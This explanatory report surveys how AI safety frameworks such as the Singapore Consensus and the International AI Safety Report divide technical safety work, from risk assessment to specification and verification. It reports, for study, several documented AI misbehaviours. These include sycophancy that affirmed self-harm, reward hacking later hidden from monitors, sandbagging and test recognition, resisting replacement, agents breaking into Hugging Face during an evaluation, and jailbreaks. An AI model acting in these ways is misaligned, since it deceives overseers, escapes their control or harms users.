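# How national and international frameworks divide technical AI safety work

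## What the frameworks are and who writes them

Technical AI safety work is research and engineering to prevent artificial intelligence (AI) systems from causing harm, and to limit the harm when prevention fails. It includes testing a new system for dangerous abilities before release, training it to behave as its developers intend, and monitoring it once people use it. Governments, international bodies and groups of scientists have written documents that divide this work into parts. In this report, "framework" means any such document, whether it is a consensus paper, a strategy, a standard or an official code. The term excludes policies that companies write for their own models, which are called company safety frameworks.

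The frameworks define the field by the purpose of the research. The *Singapore Consensus* (Tegmark, Mindermann and colleagues, 2025), the best-known of them, covers research "focused on making AI more trustworthy rather than merely more powerful" and leaves out research on AI policy. The two purposes can overlap. For example, an AI agent (a system that plans and acts with little human oversight) that makes fewer mistakes is both safer and easier to sell. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) calls progress on reliable agents "as much an enabler of innovation as a safeguard".

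Both editions of the Singapore Consensus deal mainly with general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can perform, or be adapted to perform, a wide range of tasks. Chatbots and image generators qualify, but self-driving cars do not. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts programs that predict protein structure as general-purpose, because researchers can adapt them to related tasks such as predicting how proteins interact.

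An AI model is a trained program that turns inputs into outputs. An AI system is the model together with filters, tools and interfaces. Bengio and colleagues give the example of GPT-5, a model, and ChatGPT, a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and other parts. The difference matters for safety because some safeguards, such as a filter that blocks dangerous questions, are part of the system but not the model. Anyone who obtains the model alone does not get those safeguards.

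People divide technical AI safety work because no single body could do all of it. For biological weapons, for example, Casper and Mindermann want studies of how much a model adds to a would-be attacker's abilities, filters that keep weapons-relevant text out of training data, and screening of commercial orders for synthetic DNA. A government laboratory can run the studies, but the filters are mostly a job for whoever trains the model, and the screening falls to companies that sell DNA and may never touch an AI model. A funder has to know which of these jobs lacks money, a regulator has to know whom to hold responsible for each, and an institute with a few hundred staff at most has to choose which to take on. The choice of headings can also affect funding, since a kind of work that none of them names is probably easier to leave out.

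### Five kinds of document

The frameworks differ in what they are for, and it is easy to misread one by treating it as another.

A review of evidence sets out what researchers know and how well they know it. The main example is the International AI Safety Report, which makes no specific policy recommendations. A research agenda lists what researchers do not yet know and ought to find out. The Singapore Consensus is a research agenda. Casper and Mindermann present it as a complement to the International AI Safety Report that focuses on the agenda, and they state that it is "not a policy document".

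Governments write national strategies to announce what they intend to do and pay for, so national interest openly shapes the choice of topics. One example is *America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published in 2025. A standard or official code, such as the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), sets out what organisations should do, or in some cases must do, to show that they manage risk. An institute's work programme shows outsiders how one body will use its own staff and budget. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, published its programme in 2025 under the title *Research Agenda*, so a document's title is not a reliable guide to its type.

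The same phrase can be more binding in one kind of framework than in another. The Singapore Consensus presents shared reporting of serious incidents as something to study and build, while an official code can require it by a set deadline.

Some of the overlap between the different kinds of framework comes from borrowing. The 2025 Singapore Consensus drew on the International AI Safety Report, priorities from the UK institute and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, and research lists from the developers Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

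### From Bletchley to Singapore

The current series of international documents began with the AI Safety Summit, which the United Kingdom held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The governments there issued the Bletchley Declaration, which associated particular safety risks with the "frontier" of AI, meaning the most capable systems. They also asked for a shared account of the evidence. In *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal and a Turing Award winner, writes that his mandate as chair came from a resolution by 30 countries and representatives of the EU and the United Nations, and that the inspiration was the UN's climate panel, the IPCC.

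The first full edition of the International AI Safety Report came out in January 2025. The International AI Safety Report (2026), the second edition, came out on 3 February 2026, shortly before a further summit in India. The second edition is organised around three questions: what general-purpose AI can do, what emerging risks it poses, and what ways of managing those risks exist and how well they work.

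The International AI Safety Report is only partly comparable to the climate panel's reports. Governments approve the climate panel's summaries line by line, but for the AI report they only nominate experts to an advisory panel that gives technical feedback. A writing team of over 30 people drafts the text, and outside specialists review early versions. The advisory panel then comments on a consolidated draft, as do companies, civil society organisations and a group of senior researchers. The writers decide what to do with the comments, so the text can be blunter than a negotiated one, but the governments that nominated panel members have not agreed to any of it.

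The 2026 edition lists 29 nominating countries, alongside the EU, the OECD (an organisation of mostly wealthy economies) and the UN. The countries include China but not the United States, although OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft all reviewed the draft.

Bengio and colleagues also narrowed the report's scope between editions. The 2025 edition included bias, environmental impact, privacy and copyright, while the 2026 edition covers only risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, partly to complement the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a newer body with a wider scope.

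That panel has now reported, though only in preliminary form. The UN General Assembly created it in 2025 through resolution 79/325, and the United Nations (2026) announced the first results on 1 July 2026, a few days before a meeting of governments in Geneva. The panel has 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity. Seven domains structure the findings in the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report*:

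- AI science, advances and trajectories
- societal applications in science, health, education and agriculture
- economic implications
- security, systems and environmental implications
- human rights, information and democracy
- cultural and individual flourishing, autonomy and child safety
- management, governance and reliability

Most of these are areas of life that AI affects. None is a kind of technical safety research, and only the fourth and the last come close. A minister could use the list to see which departments have a stake in AI, but it would not help them much in deciding which safety research to fund. The panel plans to have its next annual report ready for a second meeting of governments in New York in May 2027.

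The Singapore Consensus grew out of the International AI Safety Report. On 26 April 2025 Singapore hosted a conference to turn the Report's account of the evidence into a list of research priorities, and the first edition followed in May. A second conference took place on 18 and 19 May 2026, and the second edition appeared that July.

Many of the same people wrote these frameworks. Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report, co-chairs the UN panel with the journalist Maria Ressa, and sat on the committee for both editions of the Singapore Consensus. Sören Mindermann advised the Report's chair on science and helped write both editions of the Consensus, and Stephen Casper belonged to the Report's writing group and both Singapore teams. This overlap is not improper and probably keeps the vocabulary consistent, but it makes agreement between the Report and the Singapore Consensus weaker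 evidence of a worldwide view than agreement between two unconnected groups would be.

### How the Singapore Consensus is made

A planning committee of eight academics from universities and institutes in North America, China and Singapore wrote a consultation draft for the first edition. The committee included Stuart Russell of Berkeley, Xue Lan of Tsinghua and Bengio. The draft went to everyone attending the conference, more than 100 people from 11 countries, who commented in writing and in person over several rounds. Staff of Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, the government agency for digital industry, helped coordinate the writing.

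The 2026 process was similar, but six people joined the eight original committee members, all of whom stayed. The newcomers included an official of the Singapore agency and Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, so the committee was no longer purely academic. More than 100 people again took part, this time from 13 countries. Employees of American developers contributed in both years, and staff of Alibaba, Ant Group, ByteDance and Huawei joined them in 2026, an improvement for a document about research that competitors might share.

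In *Strengthening global AI Safety*, officials of the Singapore agency say they hope the Consensus will give governments and developers a common research roadmap, give countries that work together a common language, and encourage universities to take up advanced safety research. They also call it a living document, and it now has a second edition.

"Consensus" here means little more than agreement that the listed topics deserve research. The published accounts of the process describe rounds of comment and mention no vote. Contributors speak for themselves, so the presence of an OpenAI or Huawei employee on the list commits neither company. Scientists who thought the whole approach mistaken were presumably less likely to attend the Singapore meeting. The UN panel uses the word in much the same way. In the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel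 on AI* (2026), members affirm broad agreement with the findings but don't have to endorse every point.

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, from the Singapore Conference on AI, describes a key goal of the 2025 meeting as "identifying and prioritising" research areas. Identifying them has gone much better than prioritising them. Casper and Mindermann report a high level of agreement on priorities but concede that not all contributors agree on how best to rank the research objectives. They list the directions that experts judge most urgent under seven policy headings, such as cyber misuse and child safety, but rank neither the headings nor the directions. The list therefore gives only limited help to a funder who can afford a small part of it.

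Tegmark and colleagues do not claim that their definitions are better than anyone else's, since researchers use many that differ. Casper and Mindermann note that the contributors drafted the 2026 text in English and represent only some parts of the world. They add that an estimated 6.8 billion people do not use generative AI and have little part in the discussion.

The second edition's most consequential caveat is that market incentives alone did not get known methods into use. It says researchers had predicted some prominent incidents of the past year and had known for years how to mitigate them. If that is right, avoidable harm would continue even if a complete list of research topics were fully funded. Tegmark and colleagues had already called technical solutions necessary but not sufficient, and the second edition uses these incidents to make the point more sharply.

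### The areas

An area is a top-level division of the work in a framework. The 2025 Singapore Consensus has three areas, and the 2026 edition has four.

Risk assessment means finding out how likely and how severe a potential harm is. Development is the technical work, before release, of defining how a system should behave, building it to that definition, and checking the result. Control means monitoring an existing system and intervening where needed. Societal resilience, an area added in 2026, is the ability of institutions and infrastructure to resist, absorb and recover from harms that are not prevented.

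The arrangement follows the engineering principle of defence in depth, which means using several safeguards so that the failure of one does not by itself cause harm. Tegmark and colleagues had already included resilience research within control, as the last of three subsections. In 2026, Casper and Mindermann moved it to the top level because they judged from the growth in misuse and malfunctions that prevention efforts were not enough on their own.

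## Risk assessment

Risk assessment comes first in both editions of the Singapore Consensus because companies and regulators use its results to decide what further steps are needed. Casper and Mindermann note that these decisions can determine whether a developer releases a system that cost billions of dollars. A faulty assessment either exposes users to a danger it missed or keeps a useful product off the market by exaggerating the danger.

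The 2026 edition divides the area into five parts. System evaluations test what a model or system can do and how it behaves. System safety assessment deals largely with the organisation that runs the system, including whether anyone there has to act when a test finds a problem. Downstream impact assessment examines and forecasts the effects of AI on people and society. Loss-of-control assessment covers scenarios in which AI systems come to operate outside human control, with no clear way for people to regain it. Secure evaluation infrastructure consists of the equipment and procedures that let outsiders test a system without exposing the developer's secrets.

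In 2025 the area had seven parts:

| Part in 2025 | Where the work sits in 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| Audit techniques and benchmarks | System evaluations |
| Dangerous capability and propensity assessment | System evaluations |
| Metrology (the science of measurement) | No part of its own; some of it falls under system evaluations |
| System safety assessment | Unchanged |
| Downstream impact assessment and forecasting | Downstream impact assessment, risk analysis and prediction |
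| Loss-of-control risk assessment | Unchanged |
| Secure evaluation infrastructure | Unchanged |

Combining benchmarks (standardised tests) with tests for dangerous abilities makes sense, since a test of hacking skill is often a benchmark. Dropping metrology is harder to justify. Tegmark and colleagues wrote in 2025 that AI measurements generally lacked standardisation, repeatability and precision, and the 2026 edition still describes AI evaluation as an immature field. A funder who reads only the headings would no longer learn that measurement needs its own research.

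### From a measurement to a decision

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) sets out the steps between a measurement, such as a test score, and a decision about what to do. It adapts these steps from industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

In the case of hacking, the hazard is a model that can find and exploit flaws in software. A threat model sets out who might use that ability, against whom, and through which stages. For example, a criminal group might use the model to look for flaws and eventually get malware into a large company. Experts then estimate how much the model changes the odds at each stage. Campos and colleagues suggest asking a panel which hacking tasks a model would have to complete before a criminal group's chance of getting malware into an S&P 500 company rose by 10 percentage points. The model's score on those tasks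 is the indicator, and the risk threshold is the score at which the developer must take the action it has committed to.

In a fictional example from Campos and colleagues, a developer whose model reaches 60% on Cybench, a benchmark of hacking tasks, must protect the model at level 3 on a scale of how hard a model is to steal. This requirement is meant to keep the chance of $500 million in economic damage below 1% a year. If the developer cannot reach level 3, it must pause development until it can.

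The 1% limit is a risk tolerance, the amount of risk that society will accept. The tolerance and the model's capability together determine how strong the safeguards must be. Suppose, for illustration, that criminals have a 2% chance each year of stealing the model and a 50% chance of causing the damage if they do. The yearly risk is then 1%, exactly the limit. If the next model raises the 50% to 80%, the developer has to reduce the chance of theft to 1.25% to stay within the limit.

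*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) reserves "risk threshold" for a level of estimated risk and calls a level of measured ability a "capability threshold". A company can estimate the risk of each new model and compare it with the risk threshold, or it can use the risk threshold to set a capability threshold in advance. The second approach probably makes release decisions easier, because measuring a model's hacking score is easier than estimating the chance of a cyberattack. But any mistake in the threat model then carries over into every later decision.

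In practice, most of this chain is weak. In aviation, the US regulator allows less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Campos and colleagues knew of no AI developer that had explicitly set a comparable tolerance by early 2025, and they concede that the link between capability and risk remains difficult to quantify. The indicators can also be vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company's safety framework 25% for how well it defined its thresholds. The company named categories of benchmark for its initial screening, but no particular benchmarks or scores. For its closer tests, it used words such as "meaningful" and "significantly" without enough detail on what would count.

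A company that sets its own thresholds can also change them. Casper and Mindermann note that some developers have recently revised their safety frameworks after crossing an earlier threshold or when a regulation took effect. Such revisions may be justified, since early thresholds were partly guesswork, but a threshold doesn't constrain a developer who changes it whenever a model reaches it.

### Capability and propensity

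An indicator can measure capability (what a system can do) or propensity (what it tends to do). Capability matters most in deliberate misuse, because a human attacker supplies the intent and a model's tendency to refuse helps only until the attacker finds a way around it. Propensity matters more for harm that nobody intended. For example, many agents could delete a company's files, but the danger depends on how often they do it unasked.

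Casper and Mindermann report evidence on both capability and propensity. Frontier models have surpassed PhD-level experts at helping to develop virology laboratory protocols. Some current systems have also used what ability they have to undermine human control in certain scenarios, for example to avoid replacement.

Testers have to measure capability and propensity differently. To measure capability, they try to draw out the model's best performance, a process researchers call elicitation. A low score is ambiguous because the model may lack the skill or the testers may have elicited it poorly. Campos and colleagues want testers to put in as much effort as a real attacker would, and to repeat the tests as training proceeds and as people find better ways to use the model. To measure propensity, testers need a situation in which the model could behave well or badly, and the result depends heavily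 on the situation they choose. Casper and Mindermann conclude that current tests cannot rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour.

### Whether a test measures what it claims to

Validity is how well a test measures what it is meant to measure. Tegmark and colleagues distinguish three kinds of validity and find that AI tests are often weak on all three.

A test has internal validity if its score reflects a real ability rather than an artefact of the test. In 2023, researchers demonstrated that GPT-4 could draw a unicorn in TikZ, a language for making diagrams. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, observe that this looks less impressive if the training data may have contained many such drawings. An outsider who cannot inspect the data cannot tell whether the model produced the drawing by reasoning or from memory.

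A test has construct validity if it measures the abstract concept it is meant to measure, such as deception or power-seeking. Tegmark and colleagues cite tests of AI systems' "values" whose results changed a great deal with simple changes to the experimental design. Those tests may have measured how a model reacts to the format of a question, and the model may have no stable values.

A result has external validity if it holds outside the test. In biology, for example, models do very well on written questions about laboratory work, but their scores don't show whether they help people do that work. Researchers can test this with an uplift study, which compares how well people do a task with and without an AI system. Casper and Mindermann place such studies under downstream impact assessment.

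### A randomised trial in a biology laboratory

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report what they describe as the largest and longest trial of this kind. They recruited 153 people in the Boston area with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave everyone four hours of training in using large language models (LLMs, the models behind chatbots). They then randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet without AI tools, and 77 to use the internet and the leading LLMs from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off.

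The trial ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, with 39 sessions of four hours each. Participants worked alone on five tasks that together model how someone might build a virus from a known genetic sequence:

- measuring small volumes of liquid accurately
- keeping human cells alive in culture
- assembling pieces of DNA (molecular cloning)
- producing a virus, for which the trial used an adeno-associated virus
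- measuring an amount of RNA

Participants received goals but no protocols, and had to pick the right materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

The preregistered main outcome was completion of the core sequence of cell culture, cloning and virus production. Four people in the LLM group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed it. The ratio of the two rates was 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), so the data fit anything from LLMs cutting the success rate by three-quarters to LLMs multiplying it by more than two and a half.

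The trial's finding of "no significant difference" is much weaker than a finding of "no effect" would be. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%, but there were so few successes that they calculate the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

Other results suggest a modest benefit. In cell culture, 68.8% of the LLM group succeeded against 55.3% of the internet group, a difference that just missed statistical significance, and the LLM group succeeded about six days sooner. LLM users were also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. Hong and colleagues then pooled all five tasks in a Bayesian model that also allowed for differences in skill between participants. They estimated that LLMs multiplied the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability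 that LLMs helped at all. Because they chose this pooled analysis after the trial, it deserves less weight than the main outcome, but it makes better use of the data.

The participants' records show that the models often produced wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials for molecular cloning. Novices were poorly placed to notice these errors, which may help explain why the benefit was small. Both groups also rated YouTube as more helpful than any single LLM, perhaps because handling cells is easier to learn by watching.

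The trial is good evidence that benchmark scores overstated what LLMs could do for novices in mid-2025. It also gives later studies a baseline and a method, since counting intermediate steps picks up progress that a pass-or-fail result misses. It cannot set an upper limit on what later models could do. Better models may stop giving wrong DNA sequences, and Hong and colleagues mention newer biology tools that already make fewer of these errors. Novices' need to learn by watching may last longer. Because models, the tools built around them and people's skill in using them all keep changing, Hong and colleagues caution against using their results to estimate worst-case risk. The trial also does not show whether novices could carry out a whole project, since participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or join the steps together. According to Casper and Mindermann, several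 developers were reporting by July 2026 that their evaluations no longer ruled out "high" biological misuse risk. These reports are compatible with the trial, which tested older models and left a lot of uncertainty even about those.

Trials like this are also slow. The last session was in August 2025 and the paper came out the following February. OpenAI released GPT-5 while the trial was running, so the researchers added it. Some other evidence on downstream impact arrives sooner. Casper and Mindermann cite an analysis of a Reddit forum about ChatGPT, where posts about attachment and emotional dependence rose sharply nearly six months before mainstream journalists reported the problem.

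Analysts have to borrow methods from fields such as nuclear safety to assess harms that have never happened. They can start from one failure and trace what might follow (an event tree), or start from an accident and work back to its possible causes (a fault tree). Insurers' methods are less suitable, according to Tegmark and colleagues. They work well when a loss is easy to express in money, but they can miss harms caused by interacting risks.

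### Assessing loss of control

Loss of control is the clearest case of a harm that analysts have to assess before it happens. Casper and Mindermann call the work "much more of a predictive pursuit than an empirical science". Tegmark and colleagues reported that experts disagreed widely in 2025, with some thinking loss of control within several years was implausible and others that it was likely.

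Researchers have made loss of control more concrete by testing abilities that a system would need to cause it, including copying itself to other computers, resisting shutdown, persuading people, acquiring money or computing power, and doing AI research. Casper and Mindermann treat the results as early evidence about these abilities and say that current systems still cannot cause a full loss of control. But they worry about autonomous agents that already earn money through cryptocurrency transfers to keep themselves running, and report credible fears that some could soon behave like an invasive species in cyberspace.

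Component tests leave out two of the routes that Casper and Mindermann describe. People might deliberately release a highly autonomous system. Institutions might also gradually hand over economic and political influence to AI, without any system resisting anyone. No test of a single model would detect this gradual route, which is a problem for political scientists and economists at least as much as for software testers.

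Tegmark and colleagues recommended a different approach: estimating how likely each promising method of keeping control is to work. They pointed to an attempt by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) to do this for a scheme in which weaker AI systems oversee stronger ones. A probability of failure would at least fit into the chain from measurement to decision, although nobody can yet check such an estimate against real failures.

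### The worst behaviour found is only a lower bound

If testers get a model to do something harmful, they know that its worst possible behaviour is at least that bad, but not how much worse it could be. Casper and Mindermann conclude that most AI risk evaluations tend to underestimate the worst case.

The main example is OpenAI's GPT-4o. In April 2025 the company's evaluations reportedly failed to detect that the model had become excessively sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The model then affirmed unhealthy behaviour in some users, including self-harm.

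Risk assessment is difficult partly because tests cover far fewer conversations than real use. If a model behaves badly in one conversation in 100,000, a developer that tests 1,000 conversations has about a 99% chance of seeing nothing wrong. Across ten million conversations with real users, the behaviour would occur about 100 times. More testing helps only if the tests resemble how people will use the model. Tegmark and colleagues mention a system that consistently gave bomb-making instructions when users asked in Morse code, a flaw that researchers discovered only after its release. In a large competition in 2025, participants found over 60,000 ways past the safeguards of 19 AI products.

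Casper and Mindermann describe several ways to bring the estimate closer to the true worst case. Testers can use a "helpful-only" version of the model, which has not been trained to refuse requests, and give it tools such as a web browser or a program for running code. They can also make small changes to its weights (the numbers learned in training) or its internal activity to see whether a hidden ability appears. Developers can add red-teaming, in which people try to provoke failures.

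These methods are better suited to finding dangerous abilities than harmful tendencies. Testing a helpful-only model gives a better idea of how much a determined attacker could learn about weapons. It would probably have done little to reveal GPT-4o's tendency to agree too much, which was not an ability hidden behind refusals. Even for abilities, Casper and Mindermann say that no established method gives high confidence about the worst case. Decision-makers therefore need to set thresholds below the level that would be dangerous, but nobody knows how far below.

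### Models that recognise a test

More and better tests may not make a risk assessment more accurate if a model can distinguish tests from real use and adjusts its behaviour, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Running more tests will not expose a model that behaves well only when it identifies a situation as a likely test. A model might also deliberately perform badly to hide an ability, which researchers call sandbagging.

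This has already made some results unreliable. Casper and Mindermann describe an evaluation of Anthropic's Claude 4.6 model by Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour. The model's output so often mentioned that it might be in a test that Apollo concluded its evaluations could not give reliable evidence that the model was aligned, meaning that it behaves as its developers intend.

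Researchers have proposed removing the cues that reveal a test, making tests harder to game, watching for suspicious behaviour while a test runs, and designing controls that future systems would find hard to evade. All of these seem worth doing, but none is sufficient. Casper and Mindermann say it is unclear how reliably future systems will recognise even a well-designed test. Monitoring a model's written reasoning works only if the model writes down its suspicions, so the absence of such remarks is weak evidence that it has not recognised the test. A developer could also train a model to stop mentioning tests, which could make the evidence look better without changing the model's behaviour.

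Evaluation awareness undermines tests of propensity more than tests of capability. A model that completes a hacking task has the skill whether or not it detects that it is being tested, so a dangerous result is still valid evidence. A reassuring result is weaker evidence than it used to be, because the model may have detected the test and behaved differently.

### Companies and outside evaluators

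Casper and Mindermann point out that a developer whose tests reveal worrying behaviour might escalate the finding quickly or play it down to protect other priorities. In a system safety assessment, assessors therefore examine procedures and incentives, and check whether safeguards would survive human error or a malicious insider. Campos and colleagues recommend, for instance, that the executive who advises on risk should not be the one who makes the risky decisions. Organisational audits are still uncommon in AI, and companies mostly check their own work.

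Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, want outsiders to do much more of the checking. They define a frontier AI audit as rigorous verification of a developer's safety and security claims by a third party with deep access to non-public information, and they say no existing audit fully meets that definition. As of December 2025, most outside evaluators had the same access as an ordinary user, and their assessments were one-off, usually under confidential contracts. Bengio, Casper and Mindermann are among the paper's many authors, so its support for outside audits is not independent of the Singapore Consensus.

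Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance. Level 1 is the best current practice, and they recommend it as a baseline for all frontier developers. At level 2, auditors see more non-public information, rely less on the company's word and look at the whole organisation. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. At level 4, auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company.

Giving evaluators more access creates what Bucknall and colleagues call the mutual privacy problem, in which each side needs something the other wants to keep private. An evaluator may need a version of the model without safeguards, details of the training data, or proof that the version under test is the one users will get. The developer has commercial and security reasons to refuse. The evaluator has to keep its test questions secret, because a model trained on them will score well without having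 the ability they test.

The ideal in both editions of the Singapore Consensus is double-blind testing, in which the evaluator cannot directly access the model's parameters and the developer cannot find out which tests the evaluator runs. Casper and Mindermann say secure methods are known to be possible, but that people still have to do the engineering and decide how much access each kind of test requires.

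Recent practice has moved towards putting evaluators inside the company. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final version of a model come too late. Some of the worst risks arise while a company is still using the model internally, and many depend on the company's procedures as much as on the model. Apollo's example is from July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking part in a hacking evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it is preparing to become an embedded evaluator, but the example supports the conclusion.

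In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced employee-like access for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR can publicly object to. Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, which is reviewing a chapter on chemical and biological weapons, needs approval to publish.

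OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors that November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged.

Embedding evaluators gives them much of the information they need, but a team that works on the developer's hardware probably cannot hide its tests from the developer. Companies also still choose who reviews them, which experts described to Reuters as a threat to independence. Nothing in the terms Reuters describes would let METR stop a release. Casper and Mindermann still list how audit results should inform decisions as a topic for further research.

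## Development: specifying, building and verifying a system

Risk assessment may reveal that a chatbot flatters its users or that a model could help someone make a weapon, but developers still have to build a system that does neither. The Singapore Consensus puts this work in its second area, development, and borrows a sequence of steps from safety engineering. Developers specify how a system should behave, validate the specification, design and implement the system, and verify that it meets the specification.

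A system can pass validation and fail verification, or the reverse. In both editions, validation is the question "did I build the right system?" and verification is the question "did I build the system right?"

### A chatbot that flatters its users

Suppose a developer specifies that its chatbot should give answers that users approve of. The developer collects user ratings and trains the model to earn high ones. In testing, users rate the chatbot highly, so it passes verification.

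It is still the wrong system, because a user who believes that his neighbours are spying on him may approve of a chatbot that agrees. Casper and Mindermann link this kind of pandering to psychosis, other mental health crises and suicide. Validation could have caught the mistake because it compares the specification with what users need, which isn't always what they reward.

The developer therefore writes a new specification, under which the chatbot must not affirm a false or dangerous belief just because the user holds it. To validate this version, the developer shows it to psychiatrists, who ask the developer to add that the chatbot should disagree gently, since blunt contradiction might drive a distressed user away.

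Next, the developer has to build the new chatbot. The developer could replace the users' ratings with ratings from people who check the answers for accuracy. It could also try model editing, which makes precise changes to a trained model. The 2025 edition of *The Singapore Consensus* suggested model editing as a possible remedy for flattery but described the current tools as limited.

To verify the result, testers pose as users with false beliefs and count how often the chatbot agrees with them, including after they push back several times. If it often does, the developer chose the right specification but built the system badly.

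Validation also applies to the finished system. The new chatbot might meet its entire specification and still make users dependent on it, if nobody had thought to rule that out. OpenAI did not catch GPT-4o's flattery before release. This was a failure of verification if the company's specification prohibited flattery, and of validation if it did not.

### Alignment, assurance and robustness

Assurance is the whole process of establishing that a system performs as intended, so it depends on every step in the sequence. A thorough test report provides little assurance if nobody has validated the specification behind the tests.

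A robust system keeps behaving as intended across a wide range of circumstances, including unfamiliar situations and adversarial inputs (inputs designed to make the system fail). A jailbreak, for example, is a prompt that gets a model to produce something its developer trained it to refuse.

Researchers define alignment in many ways, some of them incompatible. One common definition requires an AI's goals, values and behaviour to match what its creators or operators intend. Casper and Mindermann point out that scientists largely do not know what coherent goals or values, if any, today's systems have. In practice, most alignment research therefore tries to make AI behave as intended, and both editions use the word mainly in that sense.

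The 2025 edition was less consistent about this. It said that AI systems can act on stable values, and that some widely used systems placed more value on their own existence than on human well-being. This fits poorly with the unreliability of tests of AI values, which it cited elsewhere, and the 2026 discussion of specification is better for omitting the claim.

A behavioural definition is practical because people can observe behaviour, but two models can behave identically in every test for different reasons. One chatbot may contradict a deluded user because it has learned to give accurate answers, and another because it has learned that testers reward contradiction. Both look aligned in testing, but the second may fail with users who don't resemble the testers.

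The definition also depends on whose intentions count. If a company wants a chatbot that keeps lonely people talking for as long as possible, a chatbot that does so is aligned with the company's intentions. Someone should object during validation, because that step covers the needs of users and society as well as the developer's.

### Reward hacking and disagreement

The flattering chatbot is a mild case of reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score in a way its designers did not want. Both editions also describe an AI system that looked for weaknesses in how its programming work was scored, wrote "let's hack" in its reasoning, and found solutions that passed the tests without solving the problems. According to the 2025 edition of *The Singapore Consensus*, the system learned to disguise such plans when its developer trained it to avoid them. Training against the visible signs of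 reward hacking can therefore make it harder to detect without stopping it.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) uses Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, to explain why specification is difficult. Users' approval is a reasonable sign of good advice as long as nobody is trying to maximise approval, but a model trained to maximise it can find cases where users approve of bad advice. A more capable model is likely to find more of these cases, so specifications have to become more accurate as models improve.

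One proposed solution is the assistance game, in which the system receives no fixed goal and must work out what the user wants. In the version Dalrymple and colleagues describe, the human and the AI share the same reward, but only the human knows what it is. The AI does best by asking questions and responding to feedback. This would help when a user has a clear goal but states it badly. It helps less when the user's preferences are incomplete or easy to change, a problem that Casper and Mindermann regard as unsolved. For example, a flattering chatbot might gradually persuade someone to want flattery, and then correctly infer that they want it.

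Developers also have to decide what a system should refuse. OpenAI and Anthropic publish long documents that describe how their models should behave, which Casper and Mindermann call an emerging best practice. These documents cannot settle every case. The same laboratory protocol may help both a vaccine researcher and a would-be attacker. A user can also split a harmful task into requests that each look harmless, and a rule applied to one request at a time will miss this.

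Even a precise rule may not satisfy everyone. The revised chatbot must not affirm false beliefs, but people disagree about which beliefs are false, especially in religion and politics. Casper and Mindermann call disagreement over how AI should behave "a fundamentally unsolvable problem". They suggest looking for procedures that people accept even when they dislike the outcome, as many do with voting. They also warn against "pluralism washing", in which technical work on balancing opinions distracts from deeper problems, such as who holds power over AI.

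Developers can look for some of these faults before they build anything. The 2025 edition recommended red-teaming the specification, or searching for unusual situations in which a system could follow it exactly and still do harm. This probably takes less work than finding the same loophole in a trained model.

### Building to the specification

The 2026 edition lists seven headings under design and implementation, from training data to interactions between several agents. The work begins with pretraining, usually the most expensive stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous body of text and acquires most of its core knowledge. Common pretraining datasets contain abusive and even illegal material. Developers can filter it out, and researchers are working on tools that trace a model's behaviour to particular training examples, which would help developers decide what to filter.

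Honesty is a separate problem from accuracy. Casper and Mindermann call a system dishonest when it asserts something contrary to what it internally "believes", and incompetent when it has failed to form an accurate belief. More facts about business might help the flattering chatbot if it cannot recognise a hopeless business plan, but not if it praises a plan that it internally represents as hopeless. Researchers can sometimes tell these cases apart by examining a model's internal activity, but often they can't. Casper and Mindermann report that frontier models now make fewer accidental errors, while researchers have documented distinct cases of strategic dishonesty.

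Another group of methods limits what a system is able to do. Risk generally increases with a system's autonomy, the breadth of its abilities and its skill within a domain, and systems that combine all three are the hardest to control. AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins, is highly skilled but narrow and has no autonomy. A robotic lawnmower is autonomous but neither broad nor very skilled. Developers can therefore make a system safer by reducing one of the three:

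- They can restrict an agent to a sandbox, a closed environment that limits what it can affect.
- They can use machine unlearning, which is further training that suppresses what a model knows about a dangerous subject.
- They can give simple jobs to less capable models, since many users only want a fact or a summary.

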